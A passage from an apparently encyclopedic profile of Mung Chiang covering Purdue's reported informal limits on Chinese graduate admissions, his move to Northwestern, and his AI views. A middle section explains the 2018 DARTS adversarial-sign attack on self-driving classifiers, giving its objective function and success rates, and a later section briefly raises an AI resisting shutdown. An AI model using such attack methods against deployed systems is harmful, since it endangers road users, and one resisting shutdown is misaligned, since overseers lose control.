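Current and prospective graduate students say that Purdue then rejected many Chinese applicants for the academic year that began in fall 2025. The Daily Northwestern mentions reports that the university rescinded more than 100 offers, while other accounts describe rejections. The university may refuse someone whom a department has voted to admit, and an applicant who has heard good news from a professor will experience that as a withdrawn offer even if no formal letter was sent. NextShark's *Asian faculty demand Purdue reverse restrictions on Chinese graduate admissions* describes cases of both kinds.

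The Republican majority of the House Select Committee on the CCP published *From Ph.D. to PLA* on 19 September 2025. The report criticizes Purdue for hosting 16 visiting faculty members from Chinese universities and for having six professors on sabbatical in China, two of them at universities that a Chinese defense agency helps to run. It also commends Purdue's "forward-leaning approach" as an example to others. WBAA found no confirmed case of academic espionage in the report, at Purdue or the other five universities. André Carson, an Indianapolis Democrat on the committee, said that the majority had shut Democrats out of the whole investigation.

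The committee held Purdue up as a model and listed four of its new policies, on funding from "foreign adversary" countries, research security, intellectual property and travel. None of them restricts the admission of students. The committee also made a prominent example of an unnamed university where federal grants paid 402 Chinese graduate students, "enough to crew two Arleigh Burke-class U.S. Navy destroyers". The figures match Purdue's reply exactly, so this university was also Purdue. The committee described all 402 students as doing "sensitive research", although Purdue had said that it restricts access to such work.

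In December 2025, accounts became public of an unwritten rule limiting Purdue's admission of graduate students from certain countries. Inside Higher Ed's article, available as Colleges4us' *Purdue Allegedly Rejecting Chinese, Other Grad Students* (2025), relies partly on Kieran Hilmer, a teaching assistant and a leader of a group trying to unionize graduate workers. Hilmer said faculty had heard a list of "adversary" nations: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. One graduate student said the university had told admissions committees that it was highly unlikely to accept anyone from those countries for the following year. Professors described similar spoken instructions to national outlets, and said some came after their departments had voted to admit people. WVXU's *Purdue President Mung Chiang departs for Northwestern* (2026) cites *Science*, the Lafayette *Journal & Courier*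 and *The Exponent* in reporting that Purdue had "effectively blocked" Chinese students from a number of graduate programs.

An Asian faculty group at Purdue demanded that the administration reverse the restrictions, NextShark reports. Its members argued that the instructions bypassed the faculty's role in admissions, and that decisions were hard to contest because nothing was in writing. In March 2026 more than 300 people signed a letter asking Purdue to restore the lost offers and to disclose what it had done to international students on the government's behalf, according to The Campus Citizen's *Letter with over 300 signatures demands reported ban of international students* (2026).

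Purdue University's *Clarification on admissions in light of recent misreporting in certain media* (2026), dated 2 March, denied that there was a "ban of applicants" from the countries in question and cited the offers the university was already making that season as evidence. This is compatible with nearly everything the professors described, because a university can accept applications from China, admit a few of the applicants, and still tell its departments that most have no chance. The professors' accounts come from several departments and agree with each other, so some informal restriction seems likely, but how strict it was is much less clear. The country-by-country admissions figures that Moolenaar requested in 2025, updated for 2026, would do much to settle the matter.

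Chiang's part is largely unknown. The committee addressed its letter to him, but Wolfe answered it. Professors say that the final refusals came from "university leadership", which could mean the president, the provost or people under them, and Purdue has not said who issued the guidance or when. As president, Chiang was accountable for it whoever issued it. He had made research integrity at American universities one of his priorities at the State Department in 2020, so he probably sympathized somewhat with the committee's concerns, but this does not show that he ordered departments to reject people because of their nationality. Some students found his position especially hard to accept because he had come from China to study. One told The Daily Northwestern that he felt "blindsided".

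### Departure and succession

In fall 2025 Purdue's trustees extended Chiang's contract to mid-2031. WVXU reported that the terms included a base salary of $600,000 from 2026, performance pay, and another $500,000 if he stayed through June. He earned $893,815.70 in 2025. On 18 May 2026 both universities announced that he would become Northwestern's president on 1 July. Purdue University's *Purdue Trustees* (2026) reports that his wife, YingKei Hui, a physician, took a post at Northwestern Memorial Hospital.

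Northwestern is a private university near Chicago with about 23,000 students, less than half as many as Purdue. Chiang said he was attracted by its breadth, from the performing arts to medicine. The dispute over Chinese applicants was unresolved when he left Purdue, but nothing published shows that he left because of it. Northwestern had also faced federal pressure. Its previous president, Michael Schill, stepped down in September 2025. That November, the university, under interim president Henry Bienen, agreed to pay the federal government $75 million in a settlement that restored about $790 million in frozen research funds.

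This time professors helped choose him. Northwestern's search committee included faculty, staff, students and alumni, among them Ian Hurd, the president of the Faculty Senate. In June, Hurd and his successor-elect welcomed Chiang in an open letter, *Dear President Chiang…* (Hurd and Zorach, 2026), that described a faculty "unified behind the ideals of excellence in teaching and research". The Daily Northwestern found both worries and hopes among their colleagues.

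Chiang also had senior posts to fill. The provost, Kathleen Hagerty, was leaving when he arrived, and Adrian Randolph, who had led the college of arts and sciences since 2015, had announced that he would step down in 2027 (Prakash and Baker, 2026, *Weinberg Dean Adrian Randolph to step down after 2026-27 academic year*). By September, Luijten had become provost.

He spent his first day touring the campus, meeting the basketball teams and having lunch with facilities staff. He told Ahmed (2026), in *‘I’m still in orientation’*, that he would use the summer to listen. In his first convocation address, in September, he urged new students to create knowledge as well as receive it, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern’s new students soak it in* (2026). His other early messages were about the university's 175th anniversary and his plans to get to know the place. After five months,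 it is too early to judge his results there.

Purdue brought back Daniels as interim president on 1 July. In Purdue University's *Mitch Daniels to serve as Purdue interim president* (2026), he praised the "momentum" Chiang had generated. The trustees handled the succession more openly than in 2022. They announced a national search and surveyed people inside and outside the university, which their chair, Gary Lehman, said they had not done before. They considered more than 100 people, about 30 of them in detail.

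On 5 November 2026, Purdue's trustees chose Jay Silveria as the university's next president. Silveria is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once ran the Air Force Academy and has been president of the University of Arkansas System since January 2025. His term runs from 1 February 2027 to 30 June 2032, with a base salary of $1 million, according to *Arkansas President, Air Force pilot Jay Silveria named Purdue’s 14th president* (Walter, 2026). The trustees chose him partly for his work on Texas A&M's new teaching site in Washington, which Klipsch considered "completely relevant" to Purdue's expansion in Indianapolis.

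## What Chiang has said and done about AI

### Road signs that fool a car

In 2018, while he was dean of engineering at Purdue, Chiang co-wrote a paper on how adversarial examples can fool image-recognition software. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it but a person does not. Researchers could already produce such images reliably on a computer, but the images worked poorly on a real street, because a moving camera sees a sign from changing angles and distances and in changing light. *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt to make printed signs that would still deceive a self-driving car under these conditions. Chiang was the fourth of five authors and the only one not at Princeton. The first two authors contributed equally, and the paper does not specify Chiang's contribution.

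The attacker starts with an image $x$, picks the traffic sign $T$ that the car should see, and looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \ c \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} F\big(\tau_i(x + M\cdot\delta)\big) + \max\big(\|\delta\|_p,\ L\big)$$

Each $\tau_i$ tilts, resizes and brightens or darkens the image at random, so the first term averages over $B$ different views of the same sign. $F$ measures how far the classifier is from choosing $T$, the wrong answer the attacker wants. It is positive while some other sign scores higher than $T$, and falls as $T$'s score rises relative to the others. The mask $M$ keeps the changes on the sign. The last term penalizes large changes, which people would notice, but it doesn't reward making changes fainter than the floor $L$, since very faint changes disappear in printing. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. The problem is not convex,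 so the search may miss the best answer.

Most earlier attacks began with a picture of a real traffic sign. Sitawarin and colleagues also began with company logos and blank colored discs. A classifier trained only on traffic signs still labels any picture as one of those signs, and the attacker can choose which. The researchers also built signs with a sheet of ridged lenses that shows different pictures from different heights, so that a driver might see one sign while a camera mounted lower records another. They tested these signs only indoors, with a phone camera.

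For the road test, the team printed posters 30 inches across, fixed them to a pole and drove toward them at about 16 km/h with a camera behind the windshield. When a sign was detected in a video frame, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer 93% of the time for altered traffic signs, 97% for painted discs and 52.5% for altered logos.

These rates are high partly because the team tested only two posters of each kind and picked ones that had done well in simulation. The team also used its own classifier, and a real car can check its camera against other sensors. When the team ran its full sets of images on a computer against a second classifier, which the attack had not used, only 3% to 14% succeeded. The drive therefore shows that such an attack is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would work on a car from a dealer. Adversarial training, a defense that adds adversarial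 examples to the training data, cut the success rate of altered traffic signs in computer tests from 54% to 2.5%, but 11% of the altered logos still succeeded. Researchers have not found a defense that stops every adversarial example, and much of the research has since moved to language models, where the altered input is text.

### The 2023 commencement speech

Chiang set out his views on AI policy most fully in May 2023, in a speech at his first commencement as Purdue's president. *Spring 2023 Commencement Remarks* (Chiang, 2023) covers education, research, regulation and individual rights. Forbes later published a version, *Universities as Vistas of Intellectual Conflicts in the Age of AI*, which opens with an anecdote from the end of the original. After finishing his draft, Chiang had asked ChatGPT for a speech on the same subject, and he thought the result read like "a B- high school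 essay".

Chiang opposed banning AI in education because a ban would be hard to enforce and graduates would have to work with AI anyway. He compared AI to the calculator. Children still learn to add, he said, but once calculators were common, elementary schools spent less time on speed and more on turning real problems into mathematics. The comparison supports adapting to AI over banning it, but it makes adapting look easier than it is. Pupils with calculators still had to turn the problem into mathematics themselves, whereas a chatbot will do that too, so teachers cannot simply switch to testing that skill.

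Chiang thought a pause in AI research was even less practical, because AI has no clear boundary. He said universities and companies around the world would have to stop all research that involves math. He gave the example of Thomas Cover, one of his doctoral advisers, whose work on neural networks and statistics in the 1960s became useful much later in what other people call AI.

This is a good argument against pausing AI development in general, but few people were proposing that. The pause under discussion that spring came from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published in March. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and said it did not mean a pause on all AI development. Only a few companies could train a model of that size, because it took thousands of specialized chips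 and a great deal of money. Such training was easy to distinguish from a professor's work proving theorems about statistics. Chiang did not mention the letter and may have had a broader demand in mind, but his argument does not apply to the letter's request.

Chiang could have made better objections to a pause that don't depend on defining AI. Nobody can measure how powerful a model is before training it, so a pause would have to limit something else, such as the amount of computing used. But the same amount of computing would produce more powerful models each year as training methods improved. Laboratories would also have to trust that rivals in other countries had stopped. It is debatable whether these problems would make a pause unworkable.

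### Patterns, old and new

Chiang was calm about AI in 2023 partly because he had a low opinion of its abilities. He said it was good at "reinforcing patterns, not creating patterns", and that it could imitate what it had been given but not imagine anything beyond combinations of it. He also thought the matches in which machines beat Garry Kasparov at chess and Lee Sedol at Go were unfair, because the machines used about 10,000 times as much power as their opponents. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so the machines would have used about 200 kilowatts.

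The remark about patterns was already debatable, because AlphaGo had beaten Lee in 2016 partly with a move that professional players did not expect from anyone. It is much harder to defend now, and the clearest evidence comes from optimization, Chiang's own field. OpenAI has since released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, called the field's two big open problems. One solution is an efficient algorithm for linear programming, the problem of maximizing a linear function under linear constraints. The number of arithmetic steps it takes does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other solution disproves a conjecture that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

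Rejecting these proofs because they only combine known ideas in new ways would mean rejecting most human proofs too, so that standard does not distinguish people from machines.

Chiang limited the claim to AI "as it stands today" and warned that some of the changes he described might arrive sooner than people had thought, perhaps within the graduates' generation. He was less cautious in saying that questions such as whether AI could make AI, or have a sense of itself, would stay hypothetical until there were breakthroughs in architecture and not just faster chips and more data.

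### Who should hold the off switch?

Chiang suggested that if those questions did become real, "off switches" held by individual citizens might do less harm than a ban by "some bureaucracy". He did not explain what the switch would turn off. The idea is simple for a model that runs on its owner's phone, and it fits Chiang's years of work on moving computation onto users' devices. It is harder to apply to the most capable models, which run in companies' data centers and serve millions of people at once.

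If a citizen's switch ends only that citizen's own use, a bank or a police force can still use the same model to make decisions about the citizen. A switch that shuts down the whole model would let any one person cut off everybody else, which no company or public would accept for long. A rule in between, such as a vote, needs an institution to count the votes and make the company comply, which brings back much of the government that Chiang wanted to keep out. Models that anyone can download are an even harder problem, because a switch cannot turn off the copies.

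Chiang came closest to discussing the loss of control over AI when he spoke about the off switch. He asked whether AI could one day "stop AI", but did not pursue the question. He did not discuss a system that resists being turned off, although that is when it matters most who controls the switch.

His views on regulation were more developed. He wanted "basic guardrails of accountability" in three areas: payment for the use of data, intellectual property and legal liability. He did not want government agencies to write detailed or fixed rules, because he thought governments had a poor record of understanding fast-changing technology. This approach favors courts over regulators. Its advantage is that a liability rule does not require officials to foresee every product. Its weakness is that it acts after the harm. A lawsuit helps when the victim can trace the injury to a company that can pay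 for it, but it is of little use against very large or permanent damage.

For data, Chiang proposed four individual rights under the acronym MOTA:

- Minimalism: a company or government does only as much with data as a stated purpose requires.
- Optionality: each person can opt out, to the greatest degree possible.
- Transparency: people always know what happens to their data.
- Appeal: a person whose rights a company or government violates can sue in an independent court.

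He tied these to the US Constitution, but each has a rough counterpart in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Public regulators and courts both enforce that regulation, which has applied since 2018. The acronym and the emphasis on individual lawsuits are Chiang's own.

Minimalism would constrain AI most. Developers train general-purpose models on enormous collections of text and images so that the models can serve purposes nobody has yet thought of, and it is difficult to say what the minimum use of data is for an unknown purpose. Optionality is also difficult, because removing one person's data from a trained model is much harder than deleting a row from a database. Chiang did not discuss either problem, which would have been out of place in a commencement speech, but a legislator who adopted his list would have to resolve both.

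Chiang's worst fear about AI was that it would shrink individual freedom. The gravest danger, he said, was that authoritarian governments would use it to lock in a surveillance state like that of George Orwell's *1984* "irreversibly". The concern fits his year at the State Department, where his superiors were campaigning against Chinese network equipment. But the four rights would help least under such governments, since the right of appeal depends on independent courts, which they do not allow. The rights could still help keep a democracy from becoming a surveillance state. He also called for protecting dissent and for entrepreneurs to build competing systems "outside the big tech oligopoly".

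### Physical AI and the Google agreement

In the same speech, Chiang promoted Purdue's new Institute of Physical AI. Physical AI is the university's term for AI applied to things that people grow, make or move, such as crops, factories and vehicles. The misread road signs of 2018 are an example of the risk, since a software error can cause a crash. Chiang told the graduates that some Purdue researchers were also developing AI "to check and contain AI", by which he meant privacy-preserving cybersecurity and the detection of fake videos.

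The institute became part of Purdue Computes, one of his main initiatives as president, and then of a wider plan called AI@Purdue. Purdue University's *Purdue unveils comprehensive AI strategy; trustees approve ‘AI working competency’ graduation requirement* (2025) lists research on precision agriculture, drug manufacturing, cargo drones, road safety and nutrition, as well as defense work on hypersonics and energetic materials. Much of this takes place in separately named, specialized centers, so it is hard to tell how much research the institute added and how much it grouped under its name. The announcement gives no budget or results for the institute.

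The plan has five parts: learning with AI, learning about AI, research, using AI in the university's own work, and partnerships with companies. Google is the most prominent partner. Purdue University's *Purdue, Google announce sustainability and AI research partnership* describes an earlier collaboration on AI for designing industrial buildings with lower carbon emissions. Purdue and Google announced plans for closer ties at a joint AI summit in November 2025, and on 12 January 2026 Purdue signed an agreement with Google Public Sector, the division that sells to governments and universities. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the five-year agreement creates a "Google AI Hub space" at Purdue and gives students, faculty and researchers full access to Google Cloud's AI tools. Chiang called it "a paradigm shift in academic-industry collaboration", according to Campus Technology's *Purdue-Google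 Partnership to Advance AI-Enabled Education and Research* (2026).

The deal is also odd for someone who had asked for choices outside the big technology companies. Purdue's other partners and suppliers include Microsoft, whose Copilot assistant the university has adopted, and Apple, which helped to launch a computing hub on campus. Buying from several large companies gives a university some bargaining power. A smaller part of the plan, a service called GenAI Studio, comes closest to the 2023 speech by letting researchers use open-source models. Still, few universities could supply AI to nearly 60,000 students without one of the large companies, and Chiang's speech was about the whole market, not what a university should buy.

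### A graduation requirement in AI

On 12 December 2025, Purdue's trustees approved an AI working competency requirement for all undergraduates who enter the main campus from fall 2026. It is the only one of the five parts of AI@Purdue that students must complete to graduate, although the Washington Times describes all five as requirements.

Under the requirement, students must use current AI tools effectively in their field and know the tools' strengths and limits. They must recognize when AI has influenced a decision, explain their use of it clearly, and defend decisions based on it. They must also be able to adapt to later developments in AI. An examiner can test all of these abilities except the last, for instance by giving a student a flawed AI analysis and asking what is wrong with it. There is no obvious way to test whether students can adapt to developments that have not happened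 yet.

The trustees left the standard to the provost, Patrick Wolfe, who works with the deans to write criteria for each discipline and keep them up to date. This is sensible, since a historian and a chemical engineer need different things from AI, but the requirement could be demanding in one college and a formality in another. Purdue University said that a working group had begun on the idea in summer 2025 and that the University Senate had advised through its curriculum council. Professors therefore had an advisory role, while administrators have final authority over the criteria. Some professors had reason to be concerned about that arrangement after the 2022 dispute over how the trustees chose Chiang.

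Wolfe also asked every college to set up an industry advisory board on the AI skills employers need and use it to revise the curriculum each year. Annual revision makes sense because the tools change so quickly. But employers are better judges of which software graduates should know than of when graduates should not trust it. In 2023 Chiang wanted students to "sharpen the ability to doubt, debate and dissent". The requirement's stated goals include critical thinking, but it will serve his aim only if professors insist on it.

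The requirement is also in some tension with the right to opt out, which Chiang proposed for personal data, not for coursework. Students who must show skill with the latest AI tools will usually have to give some data to the companies that run them, and the announcement mentions no exemption or alternative for those who object.

Purdue University calls itself the first major American university with such a requirement for all undergraduates on its main campus. Ohio State University had announced six months earlier that it would build AI education into every undergraduate program, starting with the class of 2029, so Purdue's claim depends on treating a separate graduation requirement as different from a change to the curriculum. Most of the first Purdue students under the new rule will graduate in 2030, and no one can compare their skills with those of earlier graduates until then.

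*Taking the Northwestern Direction Together*, Chiang's message to the university on 1 July 2026, did not mention AI. In it he promised to learn Northwestern's ways "without copying the protocol and practice from other institutions", and to support excellence across the whole university more than in "any subset of disciplines". If he keeps these promises, Northwestern is unlikely to copy Purdue's AI requirement for undergraduates soon.
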